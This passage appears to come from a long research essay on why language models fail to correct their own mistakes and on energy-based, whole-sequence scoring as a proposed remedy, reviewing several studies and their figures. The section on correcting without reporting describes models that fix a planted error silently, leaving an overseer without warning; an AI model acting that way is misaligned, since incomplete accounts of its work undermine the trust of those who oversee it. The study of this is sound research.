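and the blind spot is zero if $a_{\text{user}}$ is zero. On school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, reached the right answer 65.2 percent of the time after a user's mistake and 1.9 percent of the time after the same mistake in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971.

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that don't reason before they answer. The table gives their average accuracy on the three parts of the benchmark. The last column gives their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's own turn.

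| Kind of mistake | Questions | User's message | Own turn | Own turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question, such as 1 + 1 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Planted mistake in a school math solution | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real mistake from a language model's math solution | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The pattern also appears in a closed model and outside math. The blind spot was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and it averaged 62.8 percent when Tsui gave four of the open models puzzles about logic and tracking objects.

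A model that gets the answer right after a user's mistake can do the arithmetic, but it may not have found the mistake. Tsui scores the final answer, so a model that ignores the user's solution and solves the problem from scratch gets full credit. A reply to a user is also a natural place to start afresh, whereas a model whose own turn already reads "The answer is 3" is unlikely to write anything more. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of starting a new turn.

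### Errors the models made themselves

Planted mistakes may also differ from the ones a model makes. Tsui therefore collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected on math and factual questions, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models got between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of the cases right, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Because Tsui chose only uncorrected errors, each model's accuracy in its own turn is zero by construction, so the blind-spot formula is uninformative here.

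This result limits what the 64.5 percent can mean. If 1,000 uncorrected errors were attributed to the user, the models would correct between 43 and 108 of them. For the rest, the models may have lacked the ability, or may have failed to use it in both settings. When Tsui left out problems from two collections of very hard math, the share of math errors that the models caught rose from 6–10 percent to 10–13 percent, as one would expect if inability explains many of the failures. Some of the corrections may also be second attempts that happened to succeed. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, and says that the 64.5 percent doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

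### Correcting without reporting

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a mistake's role from that of its position. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept 30 tasks per experiment in which the model had not corrected it. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they first repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They used Qwen2.5-72B, also one of the models tested, to judge whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

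Qwen2.5-72B called the claim wrong in 17 percent of math tasks with the audit instruction alone, and in 70 percent when the claim was also repeated as a memory entry. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 0 and 87 percent. At least one of the new labels significantly increased the rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim in the same position, but still as the model's own thought, added only 7 points for Qwen2.5-72B, so neither repetition nor position can explain much of the effect. The role doesn't explain all of it either, because brackets or tags that named no role produced 17 to 23 points of Qwen's 53-point gain.

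The new labels mostly affected whether the models reported the error and barely changed their final answers. Under the audit instruction, the models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. A general warning was less effective than a new label. When the researchers told Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it called the claim wrong in only 3 percent of tasks.

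*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar separation between detecting errors and correcting them. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 percent of its errors but corrected only 26.8 percent. A Claude model detected only 10.1 percent but corrected 29.1 percent, so it must have corrected many errors that it had not identified when asked. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model can correct the errors it reports, or that it has left the others uncorrected.

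### What the training examples leave out

Tsui traces the blind spot to the polished examples used in fine-tuning, which are also the suspected source of harm from teacher forcing. To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "no", "but" and "hmm". In five ordinary fine-tuning collections, the median example contained none. In three collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30, 170 and zero. The counts probably exaggerate the contrast, since reasoning texts are much longer and "but" often doesn't introduce a correction.

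A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning texts using LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model while keeping the original weights fixed. The blind spot shrank by 76.0 percent on average. On school math, accuracy after a mistake in the model's own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent. Accuracy after a user's mistake fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, which also shrinks the blind spot, but most of the change came from the model correcting more of its own mistakes. Over 98 percent of the texts were not about math, so the model more likely learned to recheck its work than to do arithmetic better.

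A year earlier, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had put mistakes into the pretraining data. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems, in which the typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the numbers it depends on are known. In a model trained only on correct solutions, a probe could predict with 99 percent accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. When the model made a mistake, the probe detected it about 60 percent of the time, just after the model had named the quantity. The researchers used such probes to back the model up by one sentence whenever they detected a mistake, and let it try again. On one set of hard problems, this raised accuracy only from 78 to 80 percent.

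They then trained new models on solutions that contained mistakes. Before each step, a program inserted a wrong choice with a fixed probability, followed by a special token meaning "go back". When the probability was one half, accuracy on comparable hard problems rose from 78 to 94 percent, even though the models trained on the same number of tokens and so saw fewer problems.

A model can train on many mistakes without making many itself, because each wrong token can still be less likely than each right one. Suppose that two quantities are ready at some step and eight are not. If half of the training examples insert a mistake there, each wrong quantity follows in about 6 percent of them and each right one in 25 percent. A model that favors probable tokens will choose a right one, and the training has also taught it what to do after a wrong one. The training used ordinary next-token prediction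 with teacher forcing, and the loss included the mistakes. A program generated the prefixes rather than the model, so a model can learn to correct errors without practicing on its own mistakes.

Ye and colleagues could not use LoRA to add this skill to a model pretrained on flawless solutions, though retraining all the weights on enough examples worked. Tsui succeeded with LoRA, but Llama's pretraining text included mistakes and people correcting one another, so the fine-tuning may only have had to bring out an existing ability. The two studies also measured different things, since Ye and colleagues tested models on new problems and Tsui tested recovery from planted mistakes.

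### Changing the apparent author inside the network

Tsui also changed the apparent author of a mistake without changing the text. For $N$ questions, let $h_{\text{own}}$ and $h_{\text{user}}$ be the hidden states at the last token of the mistake in the two settings. Their average difference is

$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h^{(i)}_{\text{own}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}} \right)$$

Tsui subtracted a multiple of $d$ from the hidden state at one layer while the model processed a mistake in its own turn. This moved the hidden state toward the one that a user's mistake would produce. On school math, subtracting $3d$ raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9 percent to 25.8 percent, and subtracting $5d$ raised it to 31.4 percent. A random vector of the same length never raised accuracy above 2.8 percent, and adding $d$ instead lowered accuracy to almost zero.

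A vector calculated from school math questions also worked on the other two sets, although Qwen2.5-7B's blind spot on the trivial questions was too small for a clear test. Pushing too hard could reduce the gain. On trivial questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 13.6 to 48.6 percent with $3d$ but only to 27.3 percent with $5d$, and the model sometimes opened a new assistant turn, as if its own text were a user message.

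Yuan and colleagues pushed hidden states away from a probe's "error" direction, but this did not make the model more accurate. Tsui's vector represents the difference between a user's text and the model's own, and contains no information about what the error is. It is still enough to start a correction, which suggests that the network can already check the step but tends not to in its own turn. On school math, however, the strongest push closed less than half of the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, so the vector can't be the whole explanation.

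Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average but hardly moved the hidden states along $d$, so it works in some other way. Tsui suggests that the models learned in pretraining that such words tend to come before rechecking. The benchmark contains only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often adding "Wait" would cause a model to abandon a correct one.

### Models trained to reason

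In Tsui's tests, models that reason before answering had a small blind spot or none. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was right 91.6 percent of the time after a school math mistake in its own turn and 88.9 percent after one in the user's turn. Its developers fine-tuned a Llama model on 600,000 reasoning texts and did not use reinforcement learning on it directly, so its ability to correct mistakes came through next-token training.

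Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to correct their own mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) describes two such methods. SCoRe trains a model to improve on its first answer in a second attempt, and S²R rewards a model for both checking and correcting its work. Both methods improved performance on reasoning tasks.

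Their own experiment covers nine open reasoning models, some trained by reinforcement learning and others on the output of models trained that way. They took competition math problems that every model had solved, cut off each model's reasoning at five different points, and inserted a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. They then had the model continue from there eight separate times. In most cases, the majority of the eight attempts still reached the right answer on nearly all problems. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent on this measure even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between the steps.

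Expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more common right after an insertion and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. The models could also accept unfamiliar text after checking it. In one example, the researchers inserted a correct step written by another model, and the reasoning model wrote "wait", checked the step and accepted it. Rewording the earlier reasoning without changing its content lowered accuracy more consistently than the planted errors did. The rewording had removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style.

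Reasoning models also got better at locating mistakes, though the improvement varied by task. In solutions to multi-step arithmetic problems, GPT-4 found the first wrong step 44 percent of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it 91 percent of the time. In word-sorting tasks, GPT-4 found it 35 percent of the time and o3 64 percent.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got much worse results with larger disturbances. They began a model's reasoning with text from elsewhere, such as a complete wrong solution by a weaker model or thoughts about an unrelated question. Accuracy fell with every kind of text, by up to 92 percent of its original value. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a complete wrong solution raised accuracy considerably, but at best to about half its normal level.

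The two studies are compatible. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in the model's own correct reasoning, so the model could check that step against the correct text that remained. They also used only problems the models could solve. In the other study, the prefix contained no sound reasoning of the model's own, and a complete wrong solution already ended in an answer. Models seem to correct an error best when it is a small part of the text.

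Yang and colleagues also found that models can check their work too narrowly. When asked, the larger models almost always recognized that thoughts about another question were irrelevant, but they often continued the same thoughts when these appeared in their own reasoning. In 29 of the 30 failures the researchers read from a 70-billion-parameter model, the model rechecked its work, but only to see whether it was solving the wrong question correctly. When the irrelevant opening was short, larger models did worse than smaller ones. This was also true of the EXAONE Deep models, which were trained with reinforcement learning, so such training does not guarantee recovery.

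A reasoning model's correct answer is also poor evidence that its written reasoning is sound. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that these models often reach the correct answer even when an injected error has corrupted the reasoning before it.

### A theory of errors that grow

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small change in the model's hidden state. Each further token multiplies this change by a matrix $J_t$, which describes how a small change in one state affects the next. Over $T$ tokens, the effect is

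$$F_T = J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of this matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, determines whether a change grows or dies out when the matrix is applied repeatedly. With a spectral radius of 1.3, three applications make a change in the most sensitive direction about 2.2 times as large. With 0.8, they shrink it to about half. By the main theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$. The proposed explanation is that a growing error comes to dominate the model's predictions, so the model has nothing left to compare it with, whereas a user's error arrives as ordinary text that the model can evaluate.

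The theory makes four assumptions: the matrices $J_t$ have a bounded size, each hidden state equals the previous one plus an update, the largest eigenvalue is unique, and reinforcement learning updates are limited in size. None of them concerns how the model normalizes its output. In the proof that the result applies to images as well as text, Petrova and Vejsiu state that the output softmax does not affect the spectral radius. So even if the theory is right, the problem comes from what the network has learned. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that reinforcement learning can bring $\rho$ below 1 with the softmax in place.

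However, there are good reasons to doubt the theory. Its second assumption describes a different kind of network. A transformer adds updates to a running state from layer to layer at a single token, but information passes between tokens through attention, which can reach any earlier position. The theory also treats the model's own errors as changes to hidden states and the user's errors as text, but in Tsui's benchmark, which the theory is meant to explain, the model receives both as text.

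The explanation of "Wait" conflicts with the main theorem. Petrova and Vejsiu say that a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the hidden state, $\kappa$, satisfies

$$\kappa > \frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

but their proof first derives the opposite inequality. They put $\kappa$ at 0.243 for "Wait" and compare it with a threshold of 0.026, which is the value for $\rho = 0.95$. At that value, their main theorem says there is no blind spot to remove. For a Llama model they estimate $\rho = 1.31$, which makes the threshold negative, so any word at all should work.

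The reported measurements are also inconsistent. The four language models have blind spots of 64.2, 61.5, 9.8 and 7.4 percent, which average about 36 percent. But the main results, which are supposed to cover the same four models, give 64.5 percent without any correction method, the same number as Tsui's average over 14 models. Other researchers could test whether $\rho$ predicts a blind spot, but this paper is weak evidence that it does.

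### The softmax stayed the same

All the language models in these experiments are locally normalized, both before and after the changes that made them correct more errors. The clearest case is Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, it recovered from 4.5 percent of the mistakes in its own turn, averaged over the three parts of Tsui's benchmark. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3 percent, and switching on reasoning raised it to 89.4 percent, in both cases without changing the softmax or the weights.

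Changing a word in the prefix restored correction, so normalizing probabilities at each token does not make correction impossible. The claim in premise 4 that next-token models do not correct errors is therefore false as a general claim, and it doesn't follow from premises 1 and 2. After a mistake, the next-token probabilities still sum to one, but "wait" is one of the possible tokens, and training and context determine its probability.

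The experiments show that local normalization is not enough to produce the blind spot. Normalization could still have some effect. To test that, someone would have to train a locally normalized model and a globally normalized one on the same examples and compare how often each corrects itself.

A weaker version of premise 4 still holds. Models fine-tuned on polished answers tend to continue from their own mistakes, and the small models in Tsui's test missed about nine in ten of their natural errors even when the errors were presented as a user's. A model that can correct an error may also do so silently, which helps the person who wants the answer but gives an overseer no warning. Nearly all of these tests, like those with probes, concern errors that someone can point to, such as a false sum or a wrong step, rather than errors like the over-budget travel plan.

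## Models that score whole sequences

The remedy in premise 5 is a model that gives a complete text a single score. Researchers have built language models of this kind since at least 2001, but the label "energy-based" now also covers designs that never score a complete text.

Models that assign one energy to each finished response are globally normalized. Other models assign an energy to each candidate for the next token. These models still write one token at a time and are locally normalized. If a network computed one energy for each token in the vocabulary, those energies would be logits with the sign reversed. Researchers can also calculate an energy from an ordinary model's logits, which gives an overseer a new number to read but doesn't change the model.

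When an energy-based model outperforms an ordinary language model, the improvement may come from its whole-sequence score, from training on text it generated, or from spending more computation on each answer. Most experiments change more than one of these at once.

### Learning a correction

The sum over all texts makes a whole-sequence model hard to train from scratch. In *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation*, Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2020) start from a finished autoregressive model and learn only a correction to it. The probability of a text $x$ becomes

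$$p(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability under the ordinary model, $E$ is the energy that a second network gives the whole text, and $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all texts. Lowering a text's energy makes it more probable. In the experiments, the models continued a text by 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,096, so $Z$ has about $10^{188}$ terms.

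They avoided this sum during training by using noise-contrastive estimation, which turns the problem into classification. The base model, whose weights stayed fixed, continued the openings of real texts. The second network then assigned an energy to each text, whose continuation came from either the human author or the base model. They took $1/(1 + e^{E(x)})$ as the probability that a person had written the continuation. Training therefore lowered the energy of human text and raised that of machine text.

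To see which energy is best, suppose that half of the examples come from people and half from the base model. Among all copies of a particular text $x$, the share that people wrote is then $p_{\text{human}}(x)$ divided by $p_{\text{human}}(x) + p_{\text{base}}(x)$. A perfect classifier outputs exactly this share:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{E(x)}} = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x) + p_{\text{base}}(x)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x)}$$

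The best energy is the logarithm of the ratio of the base model's probability to the human probability. Multiplying $p_{\text{base}}$ by $e^{-E}$ then gives the human probability, and $Z$ equals 1. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, so the researchers estimated $Z$ by averaging $e^{-E}$ over many samples from the base model.

In the hall problem, suppose that people write the correct sum, 117, in 96 percent of solutions and the base model does so in only 80 percent. If the solutions are otherwise alike, the best energies are these:

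| Sum | People | Base model | Energy | Weight $e^{-E}$ | Base model × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 127 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

A program writes with the corrected model by drawing many drafts from the base model and picking one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. In a typical set of ten drafts, eight have 117, with a total weight of 9.6, and two have 127, with a total weight of 0.4. The program picks a wrong draft with probability 0.4/10, or 4 percent, which is how often people make the mistake. But it can only choose among the drafts it has, so if the base model wrote 117 once in 1,000 attempts, a set of ten drafts would almost always contain no correct solution.

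The example also shows that this energy measures how the base model's writing differs from people's, not whether a text is correct. If the base model wrote 127 in 4 percent of solutions, as people do, the energy of the mistake would be zero. If it wrote 127 in only 2 percent, the energy would be negative, and the correction would make the mistake more common.

Deng and colleagues also studied how the energy changes the probability of a single next token. They took the base model's 128 most probable words, sampled 10,000 continuations after each, and averaged the continuations' weights. Like a soft value, this average measures how good a word's continuations are. Applying it usually lowered the probability of words that would repeat earlier text. This required 1.28 million continuations for one token, so they reweighted complete drafts to generate text.

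### Where the improvement came from

The main comparison used perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. Lower perplexity is better. These are the results for the deeper of two sets of models, on news articles and books. Each energy model's ranges were narrow enough to round to single numbers.

| Model | Reads the text | Parameters (millions) | News | Books |
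|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | left to right | 203 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Base model plus a second next-token model | left to right | 406 | 14.9 | 18.2 |
| One larger next-token model | left to right | 408 | 13.9 | 18.2 |
| Base model plus an energy | left to right | 406 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Base model plus an energy | in both directions | 406 | 12.4 | not reported |

An energy model improved the base model, but a second next-token model of the same design did not. On news, training one larger next-token model from the start gave nearly the same improvement. On books, the energy model was ahead of the larger model by 0.8, though the two tied at 17.0 in the shallower set of models.

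The clearest gain came from letting the second network read in both directions. A network that scores a finished text can use the words after each position as well as those before it, which a next-token model can't do because the later words would include the word it has to predict. Much of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from reading in both directions, which scoring whole sequences makes possible, and little came from global normalization alone.

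Human raters compared continuations of 333 news openings. In 56 percent of cases, more raters preferred the bidirectional energy model in the table to the larger next-token model. The energy model used much more computation, because each of its continuations was selected from 10,000 drafts. The left-to-right energy models' continuations were also selected from 10,000 drafts, but raters had no clear preference between one of these models and a larger next-token model. The extra drafts alone therefore can't explain the result, and a better score must have contributed. Raters still preferred human text to the strongest energy model in 55 percent of cases.

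These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models are tiny by current standards and wrote only 40 tokens at a time. The limitations the researchers describe still apply to any score trained this way. Human text is varied and machine text is simpler, so a classifier can most easily tell them apart by learning the base model's habits. Reweighting then mostly removes that model's worst drafts. If the base model is weak, the classifier's task becomes trivial, and it learns little about good writing. Earlier work had also found that such classifiers are not robust to random changes in a text.

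### The same formula in post-training

Today's chatbots contain no separate energy network, but the residual formula describes what many of their developers are aiming for. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning on complete responses. A reward $R(x, y)$ scores response $y$ to prompt $x$, for example according to whether a program passes its tests. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one from before this training. For a single prompt, the objective is

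$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The sum is the average reward, and $\beta$ sets the price of diverging from the reference model. To find the best possible $p$, define the distribution

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

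$$R(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model, which leaves

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. The denominator of $p^*$ sums over all complete responses, so $p^*$ is globally normalized. It is also a residual energy model, with the reference model as the base and $-R/\beta$ as the energy.

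Suppose the reference model solves the hall problem correctly 80 percent of the time, a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The correct solutions then have a total weight of $0.8 \times e^2$, or 5.91, and the wrong ones have a total weight of 0.2. Dividing 5.91 by the sum, 6.11, shows that the optimal model is correct 97 percent of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would bring its accuracy closer to 100 percent and move the model further from the reference model.

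Blondel and colleagues, who state the result for $\beta = 1$, point out the apparent paradox that training is needed even though the optimum has a known formula. It is needed because sampling from $p^*$ is usually impractical, for the same reason that Deng and colleagues needed thousands of drafts. Developers therefore maximize $J$ over autoregressive models only. The last equation holds for these models too, so maximizing $J$ means finding the autoregressive model with the smallest divergence from the globally normalized one. Blondel and colleagues describe this as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one.

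A company can reweight a model's drafts by their rewards every time someone asks a question, or it can train the model until its first draft is already likely to be good. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as a way to do the computation for inference during training instead of for every input.

The reward is often a learned score for the whole sequence. Fitting it as a full probability model would require summing over all possible responses. Developers commonly train it instead on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, because the sum cancels when two responses are compared. A reward network can read the response in both directions, like the better energy network of 2020.

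The bijection between local and global models guarantees that some set of logits matches $p^*$ exactly, but training may not find it. An autoregressive model that can't match $p^*$ may also omit some good responses, because this direction of the divergence penalizes a model heavily for producing responses that are very unlikely under $p^*$, and much less for omitting likely ones.

Chatbots trained with this objective are closely related to globally normalized models, a connection that critics who contrast the two overlook. Such a chatbot writes through a softmax over next tokens, but training moves it toward a distribution defined by a score for the whole response. If it makes errors that the reward would penalize, training has fallen short of the optimum. If the reward doesn't penalize those errors, a globally normalized model with the same reward would make them too.

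### Matching samples without a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and most text has no test attached to it. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, propose a substitute called energy-based fine-tuning. The model writes several short continuations of a real text, and training makes their average features match those of the human continuation. The features are activations from three depths of a frozen copy of the model, which reads the context and continuation together. If $\phi(c, y)$ is the vector of features for context $c$ and continuation $y$, the loss for one context is

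$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \text{model}}[\phi(c, \hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}[\phi(c, y)] \right\|^2$$

Suppose a weather report can continue with "sun", which has features (1, 0), or "rain", which has features (0, 1). People write each word half the time, but the model writes "sun" in 90 percent of its samples. The average features are (0.5, 0.5) for people and (0.9, 0.1) for the model, so the loss is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

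To reduce the loss, the method gives each sample a reward equal to twice the similarity between its features and those of the human continuation, minus twice its average similarity to the model's other samples. In the example, "sun" has an average reward of 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8, and "rain" has 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. Training therefore makes "rain" more common until both continuations are equally frequent. Without the subtraction, both rewards would be equal, so training would not favor either one.

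The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on programming questions with reference solutions. They compared their method to ordinary fine-tuning with teacher forcing and to reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing tests. The last column shows the next-token loss on human-written solutions the model had not seen; lower is better.

| Method | Solved with one answer | Solved at least once in 16 answers | Next-token loss |
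|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning on tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Without using any tests, the new method did about as well as reinforcement learning. It also lowered the next-token loss further than even ordinary fine-tuning, which minimizes that loss directly. The researchers attribute this to rescaling the features, which makes the objective approximate a next-token loss for whole sequences. After training on plain code without instructions or tests, where reinforcement learning on test results isn't possible, the model solved 54.8 percent of problems with one answer, compared with 50.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

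The model's practice on its own samples probably explains much of its gain in accuracy, since reinforcement learning also provides such practice and reached a similar level. The features seem to explain why the next-token loss fell, since reinforcement learning, which does not use them, more than doubled it. The feature network's learned weights matter less than one might expect, because a network with random weights did only modestly worse and replacing the frozen copy with a model of 7 billion parameters had little effect. Some of the advantage may come from extra computation, since all the methods ran for two passes through the data and each of this method's updates takes longer than one in ordinary fine-tuning.

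The method produces an ordinary autoregressive model with no readable energy, despite its name. The name comes from a variant of the objective that penalizes moving away from a reference model. As in reinforcement learning, the optimum of that variant is the reference model multiplied by an exponential, and its energy is a weighted sum of the features. But the researchers left the penalty out of their experiments, and their method never computes the weights.

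Its training samples were only 8 tokens long. The improvement in the features persisted in much longer texts, so the method didn't just fit the first 8 tokens. But a false step early in a proof and its effect on the conclusion would never appear in the same training sample. These experiments therefore support training on text the model wrote itself (premise 3) more than they support whole-sequence scores.

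### An energy for each next token

Other researchers use energies to let a model spend more computation on a single prediction. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, train a transformer that receives a context $x$ together with a candidate prediction $\hat y$ and outputs an energy for the pair. For text, the candidate is a full set of next-token probabilities. It starts out random, and the model improves it by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

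$$\hat y_{i+1} = \hat y_i - \alpha \nabla_{\hat y} E(x, \hat y_i)$$

The step size is $\alpha$. If the prediction were a single number and the energy were $(\hat y - 3)^2$, a start at 7 with a step size of 0.25 would give the predictions 7, 5, 4 and 3.5, and later steps would continue toward 3, where the energy is lowest. A real model has to learn where the energy is low. Training runs a few steps, compares the final prediction with the true next token using the ordinary next-token loss, and adjusts the network so that the steps end closer to the true token.

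The model can then take more steps on a hard prediction, or start from several random candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy. But it still predicts one token at a time, learns from true prefixes, and doesn't score the finished solution. Its energy measures how well the next prediction fits the text so far, so the energy could be low for "150 − 127 = 23" even though an earlier line contains the wrong sum.

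Gladstone and colleagues claim that, on language, energy-based transformers have a scaling rate up to 35 percent higher than a standard modern transformer. The scaling rate is how fast the loss falls as a resource such as training data increases. The advantage was large for data and batch size but slight for parameters and total computation. The largest models they trained had 800 million parameters, and they extrapolate from these to models a thousand times larger.

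A model that improves faster with more data can still be worse at every size researchers have tested. Suppose one model's loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.100}$ and another's to $C^{-0.135}$, where $C$ is the amount of data relative to the starting point. If the second model's loss starts 20 percent higher, it catches up after about 183 times as much data. If its loss starts 50 percent higher, it needs about 107,000 times as much. A small error in the measured lines can therefore greatly change the forecast for large models. In one comparison of models with identical training setups, the energy-based model had a worse perplexity than the standard one on its training source, 33.4 against 31.4. It did better on three of four other collections, including school math, where it had 43.3 against 49.6. Perplexities this high mean neither model could reliably solve such problems.

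The other claim is that extra computation for each token improves results by up to 29 percent, while the standard transformer doesn't improve at all. The standard transformer had no way to use extra computation in this comparison, because it makes each prediction in one pass. It could use more by generating reasoning text, but the models were too small to benefit from that. The result therefore shows that the new design can use more computation per token, but not how it compares with another design given the same amount.

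An experiment on sequences of matching brackets separates the effect of more steps from that of choosing by energy. The numbers are percentage improvements in perplexity over the model's normal prediction:

| Training | More steps | More steps, then choosing the candidate with the lowest energy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.2 | 18.7 |
| Without random noise in the steps | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Without random step sizes | −1.5 | 0.2 |

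With the full method, choosing among candidates by energy added 11.5 points. But a model trained without random noise gained 17.2 points from more steps alone, and choosing among candidates added nothing. The best result that used this selection was only 1.5 points above the best result without it. Most of the improvement can therefore come from refining a single prediction, without using the energy to compare finished candidates.

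The version Gladstone and colleagues (2026) published at the machine learning conference ICLR repeats the 35 and 29 percent figures. The 2025 paper also lists practical drawbacks. Training and running the models both take more computation than for a standard transformer, and a badly chosen step size or number of steps often makes training unstable. The models also have trouble when many different answers are plausible, probably because training favors an energy with a single low point.

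*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy inside the network instead. In an ordinary transformer, a token's vector passes through a stack of different layers. NRGPT repeatedly applies one layer, which is designed to move the vector along the gradient of an energy each time. One term of the energy corresponds to attention and another to the rest of the layer. Each token has its own energy, which depends only on that token and the ones before it.

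Dehmamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these steps lower a token's energy once the vectors of earlier tokens have settled. They add that models meeting these conditions do not necessarily perform best. They tested the design on Shakespeare, nested arithmetic and list operations, and a collection of web text, and report that it may be less prone to overfitting. NRGPT is mainly a new description of what a transformer computes. It learns to predict the next token of the training text, as GPT models do. Its energies describe the network's state at each token rather than the quality of a response.

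### Whole answers to puzzles

Puzzles are an easier setting for whole-answer scores because an answer has a fixed size and a model can revise all of it at once. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to assign an energy to an internal state that represents its current attempt at a puzzle. The network improves the state by gradient descent and stops when the gradient is small, which means further steps would change little. If it makes several attempts, it keeps the one with the lowest energy.

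With only 1.8 million parameters, the model solved 99.9 percent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard Sudokus. It used 345 times less computation per puzzle than the next-best model, whose accuracy Chen and colleagues describe as comparable, so the energy's advantage on this test was mostly efficiency. On puzzles with many solutions, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, the model also found more of the distinct solutions than the other models did. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on energy-based transformers, so the paper is a follow-up to that work rather than an independent replication. It also doesn't test the claims about language.

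The best-known commercial example is Logical Intelligence's Kona. According to the company, Kona produces a complete chain of reasoning at once, as vectors rather than words, and then uses approximate gradients of its score to revise the parts that conflict with the constraints. A language model translates between Kona and its users. Logical Intelligence announced Kona 1.0 in January 2026, with plans for trials at partners in energy, manufacturing and semiconductors. In the same announcement, it named LeCun, the best-known critic of autoregressive models, founding chair of its technical research board, so he has a role in a company that sells an alternative to them.

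Logical Intelligence's published evidence for Kona is a Sudoku contest on its website. After about a week, the company reported that Kona had solved 96.2 percent of the puzzles, in an average of 0.3 seconds. The language models in the contest, which included Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2 percent overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9 percent. Computation had cost about $4 for Kona and about $11,000 for the language models.

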